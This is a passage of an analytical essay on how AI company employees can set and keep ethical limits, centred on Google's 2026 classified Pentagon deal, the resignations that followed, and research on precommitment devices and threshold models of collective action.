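In a later interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous. The 2018 principles did include such a test, but they also ruled out certain weapons and surveillance whatever the balance of benefits and harms, and Google had removed those bans. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. By that standard, Google's principles did change, because it removed two limits on what it could decide, even though it kept its method for deciding.

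On April 27, 2026, Google signed an agreement to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed that it covered "any lawful government purpose". Turner quotes reported terms in which the two sides agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google had no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it had to help adjust its safety settings when the government asked. Turner reads "should not" as a non-binding statement of hope.

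Google defended the agreement in a statement, saying it was proud to join other AI developers in supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

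Whether the deal broke the pledge that Hassabis and Dean had signed depends on what "support" means in the pledge and what "appropriate" means in the contract. On a narrow reading, people support autonomous weapons only if they help to build, sell or use one, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Google's AI in such a weapon. On a broad reading, people support these weapons if they build the best model they can for a military that wants such weapons, and their company has given up its right to refuse. The contract's wording doesn't settle whether a commander's advance approval of a mission counts as "appropriate" oversight. If it does, the deal could permit a weapon that then chooses its own targets, which the pledge was meant to prevent.

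### Turner's campaign

By his own account, which gives only one side, Turner tried nearly every way of raising concerns available to someone of his rank. In late February, after reading that Google was close to a deal, he posted a warning in an internal discussion channel. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and he used their names to find supporters for a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed certain red lines. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

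Turner's main plan was for Dean, Google's chief scientist, to object and threaten to leave. He thought that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would ignore a speech about ethics but might listen if somebody very hard to replace was ready to quit, and Dean helped lead work on Gemini, the company's main AI model. Turner arranged for several senior employees to back Dean up, but he didn't want the plan to depend on them. He thought Google could break up a larger group by offering a few members big retention bonuses, leaving the others to doubt one another.

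The campaign had some success. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to drop its limits on military use. The New York Times later reported that the brief, along with memories of a 2018 staff protest that had led Google to drop a military contract, made some officials wary of relying on Google. But when Turner suggested over lunch in March that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, Dean did not take up the idea.

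Senior managers kept telling Turner that the leadership would never agree to "all lawful use". He didn't believe them and wrote a memo explaining why, but it changed few minds. This kind of reassurance can delay action without anyone breaking a promise. An employee who plans to object if the company signs a deal has no reason to object while trusted people say it won't sign, and once it signs, it is too late to prevent the deal.

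Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because the final terms contain no binding restrictions and Turner thinks a threat would have won at least one. The terms are weak evidence for this, since Pichai might have refused even a serious threat if he was more worried about the government's reaction than about losing Dean.

After Google signed the deal, Turner found that he couldn't do any more work, and he resigned. He had begun to think about leaving in February, when he realized a deal was likely, and he believes he would have stayed a few more months if there had been no deal. His posts show that he objected to the deal well before it happened, but he doesn't seem to have published any earlier statement that he would resign over one.

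### Explain, renounce or leave

Turner argues that people who signed the pledge and stayed at Google had three honest options. They could explain publicly how staying was consistent with it, say that they no longer held it and why, or quit. If signatories stay silent when their clearest limit is tested, he thinks they damage their own reputations, and governments and employers learn to discount the next promise that safety-minded staff make.

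A defender of the signatories could answer that the pledge covers only their own conduct and doesn't mention resigning if an employer sells general-purpose software to an army. Turner added the part about resigning. But this defense is an example of his first option, and a signatory could publish it in one paragraph. Secrecy about the contract is also a poor excuse for not doing so, since signatories can explain what they meant by "support" without revealing the contract's terms. His argument therefore works better as a demand for an explanation than for resignations. It would be stronger if the pledge had specified what signatories would do in this situation.

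Dean left Google on August 5, 2026, after 27 years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean was co-founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean said that working outside a public company would let his team make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. According to GeekWire, he told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks. Pichai had tried in several meetings to persuade the founders to stay.

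Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honored his pledge, while conceding that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean's departure could comply with the pledge without being caused by it. If the pledge had prompted him to leave, he would probably have left soon after the deal and cited it as the reason. Instead he left more than three months later and gave a different reason. He also kept ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. He may have had private reasons as well, but nobody can count those as evidence.

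Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive the same day but stayed on as Google DeepMind's chairman and became Alphabet's chief scientist. A Google spokesperson said the two men's moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Several less senior people reacted more openly. The deal left Andreas Kirsch, who does research at Google DeepMind, "incredibly ashamed", as he put it in comments to Business Insider that IBTimes UK relayed in *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Kirsch was still working there when Turner wrote his essay. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android software, resigned in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reported that he considered the decision unavoidable.

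Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped working before she resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and became uneasy when she learned about Google's contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working by using up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned about six months later, writing to colleagues that she no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm. Taking leave let her stop contributing at once while she decided whether to resign. Few people have that much leave, and a company might not notice that one absent engineer is protesting.

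### Did they have a limit beforehand?

Other resignations have been about how fast AI companies are moving. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and then accused it of putting products before safety. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time and had finally reached a breaking point. He seems to have left after a series of disappointments rather than over one event that he had named in advance. He joined Anthropic the same month.

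Mrinank Sharma warned in his letter of February 2026 that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur noted that he didn't specify why he was leaving Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, objected to its advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users. Unlike Sharma's warning, her objections are specific enough for outsiders to compare with what OpenAI later does.

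Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about three years of research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Long before he joined, Anthropic had made public its belief that it should lead because its rivals would be less careful. So he may have changed his mind about a known strategy, or found the reality worse than he had expected.

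Two senior colleagues agreed with much of his warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sam Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He added that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

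Hubinger and Marks had not necessarily lost their ethical limits just because they acted differently from Coxon. Someone can think that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own resignation would make it slightly more dangerous. Hubinger and Marks also spoke up in a way that could embarrass their employer shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

| Person | What they did | Reason they gave | Limit on record beforehand |
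|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Left OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | None known |
| Sharma | Left Anthropic | Nothing specific | None known |
| Turner | Left Google DeepMind | The Pentagon deal | Objected in advance, but no known promise to resign |
| Dean | Left Google | A new company | The 2018 pledge, which named no action |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic | Reckless competition | None known |
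| Liguori | Stopped work, then left Google DeepMind | Military contracts | None known |
| Hubinger and Marks | Endorsed Coxon's warning and stayed | | None known |

Dean is the only person in the table who had set a public limit years earlier, and he gave an unrelated reason for leaving. Some of the others may have had private limits. Zac Hatfield-Dodds published his limits at Anthropic and then judged that a major change to the company's safety policy did not cross them. The public record contains no clear case of an AI employee announcing a condition for resigning, seeing it met and then resigning because of it. The people in the table could all have acted on judgements they formed at the time, as David Robinson seems to have done when he left OpenAI.

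### The people nobody hears about

Journalists write about people who resign and explain why. They rarely hear from someone who decides that a line has been crossed, feels bad for a week and carries on. The number of public resignations is roughly:

public resignations = people whose limit was crossed × share who resign × share of those who explain why

Public resignations don't show how often staff leave when a company crosses their ethical limits, because outsiders don't know how many employees had a limit crossed. Suppose ten people in a year say publicly that they resigned from a company over a limit, and half of all those who resign for that reason say so. Then 20 people resigned over a limit. If the company had crossed the limits of 25 employees, 80% of them resigned, and personal limits work very well. If it had crossed the limits of 2,000, only 1% resigned.

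Successful objections are also hard to see. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that in February 2026, following an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. If employees on that review enforced their own limits, they succeeded without resigning, and the public would not have known without a leak. A list of resignations therefore misses cases like this, along with those in which a limit failed quietly.

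People who leave describe their reasons afterwards. A real ethical objection can contribute to the decision alongside months of boredom or a poor relationship with a manager, but the objection makes the best public explanation. A study of how often people keep to their ethical limits would therefore have to include those who stayed and those who left without giving a reason.

### Is a seat at the table worth keeping?

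People who stay often argue that they can do more good inside the company, where they have a say in important decisions. Hassabis has given one of the fullest versions of this argument, in passages that Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis spent years trying to negotiate a partly independent legal structure for it. He came to think that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis, and that it was unrealistic to set firm principles years ahead because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He decided it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be present when a safety question came up.

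This objection applies to personal tripwires as well as to boards. Google's history supports part of it. In 2018 few people foresaw that armies would want general-purpose language models, and the pledge's wording fits such models badly.

Turner replies that an insider faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board would, but with less transparency and with shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. He points out that Hassabis adopted this view only after Pichai refused the independent structure. The timing is suspicious but weak evidence, since people also learn from failed negotiations. Turner makes a stronger argument when he asks when the influence of people inside Google would ever count if they couldn't win a single binding restriction on the Pentagon deal.

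One case can't show that influence is worthless. Without Hassabis and Dean, Google might have signed sooner, or stayed in the drone contest. But defenders of staying can always say that things would otherwise have been worse, and nobody can check. Their argument would be stronger if they named a decision in advance and said how they expected to affect it. If someone stays to prevent an unrestricted military deal and the company signs one anyway, they have some evidence of how much influence they have.

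Hirschman also argued that for anyone who stays to prevent the worst, the reason to stay grows stronger as the organization deteriorates, because there is more to prevent. Someone who follows this reasoning consistently will never conclude that they should leave. Hirschman wrote during the Vietnam War and drew on an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how President Johnson's administration handled its doubters. Colleagues treated them as in-house critics, listened politely and carried on with the war. The doubters felt they had done their duty, and their colleagues felt they had heard both sides.

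A safety researcher at an AI developer could end up in the same role. Colleagues might expect the researcher to object at every launch and plan the schedule around the objection. Critics of staying add that the presence of safety staff can reassure outsiders, who assume these employees would leave if things were really bad. This matters most when employees hide their alarm to protect their influence. Hubinger and Marks are less open to the criticism because they said publicly how worried they were.

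### Who remains after resignations

The best argument against resigning may be that it leaves fewer people to oppose the next bad decision. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 40 would oppose a rushed release. When it makes one, 15 of the 40 resign, and only three of their replacements would have objected, partly because the most worried candidates no longer apply. Now 28 people would oppose the next rushed release. If ten of those resign over it and two of their replacements share their view, only 20 are left. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how each resignation could make the next bad decision easier, as happened when the railway's most demanding customers left.

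The effect of objectors leaving depends on how the company makes decisions. If any one safety reviewer can block a release, 20 cautious reviewers may protect the public as well as 40. If executives routinely overrule the whole group, its members lose little influence by leaving. Departures do the most harm when objectors sometimes persuade undecided colleagues. An employee deciding whether to leave therefore needs to know whether objections have ever changed a decision, and longer-serving colleagues can often tell them.

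Cautious people who resign can keep working on AI elsewhere. Leike took his work to a competitor, and others join research groups or advise governments. A resignation can also reach far more people than an internal memo. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Most resignations get far less attention, and public interest may fade as they become more common.

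Nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies become less careful after safety staff leave. OpenAI would be a natural place to look, since by one former employee's estimate it had lost nearly half its staff working on long-term risks by August 2024. But its models, competitors and leadership changed over the same period, so simply comparing its decisions before and after would reveal little about the effect of the departures. Resignations may embolden some of those who stay. Hubinger and Marks published their warnings in reply to Coxon's, and might not have spoken so bluntly that week if he had left quietly.

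## How one person can make a limit hold

Precommitment means binding one's later choices by a promise, a penalty or the removal of options. Researchers have tested several kinds on smokers, students and financial advisers. Nobody seems to have tested them on AI company staff who had resolved to object or resign, so the results below only suggest what might help.

### If-then plans

An implementation intention is a plan in the form "If I encounter situation Z, then I will do Y." It settles in advance when and how to act, which a goal such as "I want to speak up about safety" leaves open. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes two ways such plans seem to work. The plan makes the situation come to mind more easily, so people notice it more readily, and it links the situation to a response, so they need less deliberation to begin. A tripwire in this form should therefore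 help a person notice the situation and act. It helps less with judgment, because the person still has to decide whether an unclear case counts as situation Z.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, pooled 94 tests of these plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. The tests had more than 8,000 participants, according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011). *Weakness of the will* (2014) lists shopping, academic work, the environment, health and treating other people better as the kinds of goals researchers have studied.

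Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests, and The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* reports the averages. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random person with a plan does better than a random person without one, where 50% would mean no effect.

| Estimate | Effect in standard deviations | Chance that the planner does better |
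|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, 2006 | 0.65 | 68% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 60% |
| The same review, behavior only | 0.27 | 58% |
| All outcomes, after the stricter of two corrections for publication bias | 0.15 | 54% |

A plan takes a minute to write, so it would be worth making even if its effect were as small as the lowest estimate. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people used explicit if-then wording, cared a lot about the goal and rehearsed the plan. An employee could rehearse it by reading it aloud before each launch meeting.

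If-then plans seem to hold up worse when keeping them costs money. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments in which 240 students had to pick matching cards as fast as possible. One card always appeared early, so choosing it was fastest, but it had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with an if-then plan chose the card 72% of the time at the start and 70% at the end, while the rate for those with only a goal fell from 74% to 60%. When the card cost them money, the rate fell more sharply for the planners, from 72% to 31%, than for the others, from 60% to 39%. Bieleke and colleagues regard this as healthy flexibility. For staff at an AI developer, it suggests that a plan might help them keep to a limit when that means an awkward email, but not when it means losing their unvested shares.

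### Putting money at stake

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract with a penalty at a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 781 smokers an account they could pay into for six months but not withdraw from. Anyone who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back, and anyone who failed or skipped the test forfeited it to charity. Only 83 (11%) signed up. They put in about US$11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

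Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed to quit. Still, in a surprise test after a year, when no money depended on the result, the smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. About 9% to 15% of the control group had quit by then, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test.

The penalty may not have caused the difference. J-PAL, a research center that summarized the trial, points out that many clients also had regular contact with someone who collected their deposits, which may have helped. In the largest group of participants, if untested people count as smokers, about 59 of the 515 people who received the offer passed the one-year test, compared with about 44 expected at the control group's rate. About ten of those 15 extra quitters had turned the account down, so chance or the offer itself may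 explain much of the result.

An employee could copy the contract by giving a friend $10,000 to donate if a line is crossed and the employee doesn't object. If there is an 80% chance that the friend would follow through, the expected penalty is $8,000. That is more than the $5,000 that objecting would cost the researcher in the earlier invented example, who has $5 million in shares. But resigning would cost the researcher $2 million, so at the same 80% chance, the friend would have to hold more than $2.5 million. Penalties therefore suit a modest first step, such as objecting, much better than a resignation.

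There is also no objective test, comparable to a urine test, for whether a company has crossed a line. The friend would have to judge, and the penalty would give the employee another reason to argue that the company hadn't crossed it. A small penalty might even make the employee feel they had paid to stay silent, and the fine in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments may have had a similar effect.

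### Promises that somebody else remembers

Breaking a promise can harm a person even when no money is involved. In *Why do oaths work?*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) distinguish the damage to how the other party sees the person, how an audience sees them and how they see themselves. An employee who writes a limit in a private notebook has only their self-image at stake, and the research on excuses suggests that people can protect that fairly easily even when they break the limit.

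Making a promise in front of others isn't enough if nobody mentions it again. In 2013 the Netherlands began requiring senior people in finance to swear an oath of integrity, and later extended this to staff who deal with clients or whose work affects an institution's risk. A study based on interviews with 800 bankers found that two-thirds of the staff who took the oath did not feel bound by it (reported in DutchNews.nl, *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister*, 2016).

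The same oath had some influence when a client brought it up. In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), auditors posing as clients presented 201 Dutch financial advisers with a conflict of interest. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor referred directly to the oath. According to an earlier version of the study, Dutch regulators had expected a stronger effect. So an employee's promise will probably matter more if they make it to someone who will ask about it when it applies.

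The person who holds an employee's limits could be a friend, a former colleague or a mentor outside the company. Publishing the limits would let more people see them, but strangers may not follow the details, and the employee may choose vaguer limits to avoid embarrassment. In a discussion about accountability at AI companies, one participant quoted an argument that people who answer to "the public" end up with principles crude enough for everyone to understand. The suggested remedy was to answer to a few trusted people who look closely, in a way that others can see. An employee could do this by publishing the name of the person who holds their limits and keeping the full text private.

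### Reminders and honesty pledges

The best-known finding about honesty pledges has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. They presented two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments tried to apply the idea.

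All five researchers then joined two others in reporting that signing first didn't work. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran six studies with 5,794 people, including a close repeat of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235, and found no effect. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles on their odometers before the experiment began, which shouldn't happen if the insurer had assigned them at random. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes behavioral research, later published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to a note by Mazar on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023).

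Another famous result failed to replicate. In a 2008 experiment, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who recalled ten books, which suggested that they cheated less. *Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined new results from 4,674 people. Those who tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that chance could easily explain.

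Honesty pledges can still help a little despite these two failures, though much depends on what they say. Kristal and colleagues compared only two places to sign, so their result doesn't cover pledges in general. A much larger study, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who could evade taxes in an online game. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. However, paying tax honestly in a game is far easier than confronting a manager.

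People also stop looking at reminders. In the smoking trial, another group was offered wallet-sized cards with pictures of diseased lungs, rotten teeth or sick children. More than 99% accepted one. A year later, 40% of those the researchers reached remembered the cards and knew where theirs was, but only about one in 20 still used it to resist cravings. The cards had no significant effect on quitting.

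Alex Turner had a better experience with a picture during his campaign at Google. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that his phone regularly showed him a photograph of Alex Pretti, whose killing by a federal officer had helped prompt the campaign, and that he thought about those events when he was frightened. The earlier research on forecasts found that people often expect anger that never arrives, and Turner may have found a way to sustain his. But this is only one case, and he was already unusually determined. For most people, a calendar entry with a specific question on a specific day seems safer than a picture or a general appeal to conscience.

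### Advice for AI staff

80,000 Hours advises employees to stay ready to quit, partly by keeping some friends who don't earn a living from the company's success. It also advises them to watch for changes in their own role, because it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other work. Someone who joins to test models for danger may end up spending two years improving a product without ever facing a dramatic decision.

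Being ready to quit depends partly on savings and spending. An employee with $120,000 in savings who spends $8,000 a month could live for 15 months without a salary. If a larger apartment and a private school raise their spending to $15,000, the same savings last eight months. Shares that the employee can't yet sell shouldn't count as savings, and some safety staff have considered refusing them. Savings make it easier to act, but friends outside the company help more with judging whether a limit has been crossed. No study seems to have tested whether AI staff who follow this advice are more likely to keep their limits.

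William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, wanted principles that would be safe to follow even if his judgement was wrong. He argued that choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences fails when a person is misinformed, or when the people around them have influenced their thinking. His example was the atomic bomb, since there were plausible arguments for building it and for using it. He hoped he would have behaved like Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb.

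One of Saunders's eight principles is to avoid imposing serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He first suggested that the benefits might need to be ten times the costs. A reader objected that this would stop honest, careful people from doing almost anything. Saunders dropped the multiple and proposed something like 95% confidence that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. An employee could apply the same standard before relaxing a limit. If the case for relaxing it seems only slightly better than the case against, a small bias could account for the difference.

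Another principle is to notice when one can't live up to the others. Saunders began to work out his principles while OpenAI was drafting its policy on severe risks. The first draft left open whether the company would release a model it had rated a danger to all of humanity. He and several colleagues argued that it should commit not to, and OpenAI did. He resigned later, after losing trust in its leaders. Since he developed his principles on the job, his case can't show whether principles written before joining a company would last.

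If employees stated publicly every six months whether they would stay or leave, as Lovkush suggested, staying would become an active choice. Judging by the Dutch oath, the statements could also become a formality, which was the Anthropic researcher's objection to published red lines. Lovkush thought people might honestly post limits and later change their minds, but few would claim to have reflected if they hadn't. That may be true of the first statement, but by the sixth, an employee might count five minutes' thought as reflection.

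The two then discussed having a private conversation every six months instead. The researcher feared an inquisition, so Lovkush offered to meet one to one, on the researcher's terms, to understand their views rather than change them. The researcher seemed to accept that this would be useful, but they parted without exchanging contact details. Repeating old answers is harder in a conversation than in a written statement, because a friend can ask what happened to the worry from last time. The conversation would work better with fixed questions, such as "What came closest to crossing one of your lines since we last met?"

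### Rewriting a weak line

Consider the limit "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously." It doesn't say what would count as evidence, what level of seriousness the employee has in mind or how soon they would leave. It also offers no response milder than giving up the job. A stronger version might read:

> If the company sets a release date that gives outside testers less than six weeks with the final version of a major model, I will object in writing to the head of safety within three working days. If it releases the model on those terms, I will give notice within 30 days. The company promised six weeks in January 2026, and later changes to its policy do not alter this limit. Maya, a friend who has never worked in AI, will ask me on the first of every month whether either has happened, and she will decide any doubtful case. I can loosen the limit only with her agreement,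 90 days after giving her my reasons in writing, and never while a release that would cross it is planned or in dispute.

| Part | What the new line specifies | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | A release date that leaves under six weeks for outside testing | The employee treats the date as a scheduling matter, or waits for a feeling of outrage that never comes |
| Fixed baseline | The promise of January 2026 | Testing shrinks a little with each release, or the company amends its promise |
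| Deadline | Three working days to object and 30 days to give notice | The employee keeps waiting for a better moment |
| First action short of resignation | A written objection | The employee stays silent because the only alternative is to quit |
| Named outsider | Maya asks every month and settles doubtful cases | Friends at work, shares or a convenient reading of the words sway the employee's judgement |
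| Rule for revision | Maya's agreement, a 90-day wait and a freeze | The employee rewrites the line just as it becomes expensive |

The first deadline starts when the company sets the release date, because an objection after the release would come too late to prevent it. The employee may have a duty to keep that date secret. They could tell Maya only that the first stage has begun, but should first check whether their contract allows even that. The release is public, and Maya could ask the testers how long they had to test.

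Maya may also notice a breach that the employee misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the employee has a 70% chance of noticing a breach and Maya, who reads the company's safety reports, has an independent 50% chance. At least one of them will then notice 85% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). If her questions also raised the employee's chance of judging correctly from 60% to 80%, and the chance of acting from 50% to 70%, the limit would hold 48% of the time instead of 21%. Even on these hopeful assumptions, it would fail slightly more often than not.

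The new line covers much less than the old one. For example, the company could cut its security team in half without crossing it. The employee could therefore keep the original sentence as a soft line with a milder response: "If I start to doubt that the company takes safety seriously, I will tell Maya within a week and we will list the evidence on both sides." That would bring in someone else's judgement early, without requiring the employee to resign because of a passing feeling.

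### Will the line be in the wrong place?

Demis Hassabis's objection that lines drawn years ahead will probably be in the wrong places also applies to the redrafted limit. Six weeks of testing may be far more than some future model needs, or far too little.

He is probably right that many lines will be misplaced. But the alternative is to decide when the case arises, and by then the employee may have shares, a deadline and a team that wants to launch. Let m be the chance that a line set in advance triggers an unnecessary action, and C the cost of that action. Let b be the chance that the employee, deciding without a line, would wrongly stay silent about a real danger, and D the cost of that silence. If the line would reliably prevent the silence, it is worth having when

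m × C < b × D

Suppose the line is wrong 40% of the time, judgement under pressure fails 20% of the time, and a wrongful silence does 10 units of harm. If the line requires only an objection, and an unnecessary objection does 1 unit of harm, the line does 0.4 units of expected harm and prevents 2. If it requires immediate resignation, and an unnecessary resignation does 8 units of harm, its expected harm rises to 3.2 and the employee would do better without it. Hassabis's objection is therefore much stronger against automatic resignation than against a line that first requires a memo or a conversation.

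A line can also be wrong because it misses something dangerous. An employee who stays alert can still object to a release that crosses no line, so the gap does harm only if they start to think that anything short of the line must be acceptable. The soft line in the previous example is meant to guard against that.

It also helps to name the facts that would justify changing a limit. The framework for military contracts that Turner proposed to Google did this for two standards, on human control over the use of force and on AI profiling, which were firm but not necessarily permanent. Google's chief scientist and a review body could retire either standard if Congress passed substantial laws on these uses and a supermajority of the body agreed. To dissolve the body, the company would have had to give advance notice and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance. Google never adopted the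 framework, so nobody knows how well these rules would have worked.

### Choosing a rule for revision

An employee needs some way to correct a misplaced line that they can't easily use as an escape. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A change of mind during a tense week before a launch | The employee starts the clock early, or colleagues change their views slowly over years |
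| Outside consent | A revision that convinces only the employee | The outsider defers to the employee's expertise, or hears only one side |
| No revision while the trigger is being met | Rewriting the line in the very case it was written for | The employee relaxes the line before any particular release is planned |

A waiting period works only if it is longer than the warning the employee gets. Suppose that on March 1 the company schedules a release for April 15 with four weeks of outside testing, which is less than the employee's limit requires. If the employee asked to revise the limit that day, a 30-day rule would let them do so on March 31, before the release. A 90-day rule would hold them to the original limit until May 30. But if the company announced the move to four-week tests six months ahead, even a 90-day wait would end before the first such release.

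Outside consent is the only one of the three rules that tests the reasons for a change. It depends on the employee choosing someone who doesn't mind disappointing them and will hear the opposing case. Maya could ask to speak to a former employee or an independent tester before she agrees. To tell a considered revision from erosion, she can ask whether the employee would have accepted this argument on the day they wrote the limit, even if she knows little about AI.

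The freeze is the simplest rule to apply and covers the moment of greatest temptation, but it is also the most likely to force a mistake. For example, the outside testers might finish all their work in five weeks and say publicly that they need no more time. Under the freeze, the employee would still have to send the objection, which would do little harm, and then resign for no good reason.

The smoking contract dealt with a similar problem by defining a narrow exception in advance. Clients normally had a week after the six months to take their test. The bank gave three more weeks to those who couldn't make it, for example because they were working elsewhere, but still didn't let them withdraw the money. Similarly, Maya could be allowed to postpone the employee's resignation once, for 30 days, if new facts appear that the employee did not produce. This exception leaves the limit unchanged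 and gives them both time to find out whether the testers really were satisfied.

Loosening a limit should require all three rules, because each covers gaps in the others. A stricter limit can take effect at once, because an employee under pressure from a launch is unlikely to tighten a limit out of self-interest. If the new limit proves too strict, they can apply to loosen it under the same three rules.

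## What colleagues, employers and the law can add

A friend like Maya can question an employee about a limit, but she can't read internal test results or speak in a launch meeting. Colleagues who share the limit can do both, and twenty of them would be harder to replace than one. The Palermo experiment suggested that people also find it easier to refuse when others beside them refuse aloud.

Sharing a limit with colleagues could help at each stage, from noticing a breach to acting on it. If five colleagues each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a breach, at least one of them would notice 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because people who attend the same meetings tend to overlook the same things. An agreed text also makes it harder for one person to reinterpret a word like "serious" to suit themselves, though the whole group can still reinterpret it together. Sharing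 a limit probably helps most with acting, because each person who objects makes it safer for the next to do so.

### Who goes first?

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analyzed decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers. An AI researcher on a work visa would presumably have a higher threshold than a citizen with savings.

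Imagine 100 employees who agree that their company has crossed a line. One will object even if nobody else does, so that person's threshold is 0. Another will object after seeing one person do so, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first objection prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all 100 object.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first employee still objects, but nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

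In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r = F(r). An outsider who saw the single objection might conclude that the other 99 employees didn't care, although most of them would have joined a slightly larger protest. A lone resignation from an AI company is similarly poor evidence of what the person's colleagues think.

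Granovetter's paper did not test the model on real events, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out. They also doubted that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, the chance that a person with threshold T acts when L percent of the group is already acting is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a smaller m means more randomness. With m = 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with a threshold of 2 who has seen one person act out of 100 has a 45% chance of joining at each step. Someone will therefore probably fill the gap soon, and the group no longer depends so heavily on one missing person.

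This is encouraging for groups that have time to wait, but a launch may be only days away. Macy and Evtushenko also let people drop out after joining, as rioters can. An employee who resigns usually can't get the job back, so people deciding whether to resign may act on impulse less often than in the simulation.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

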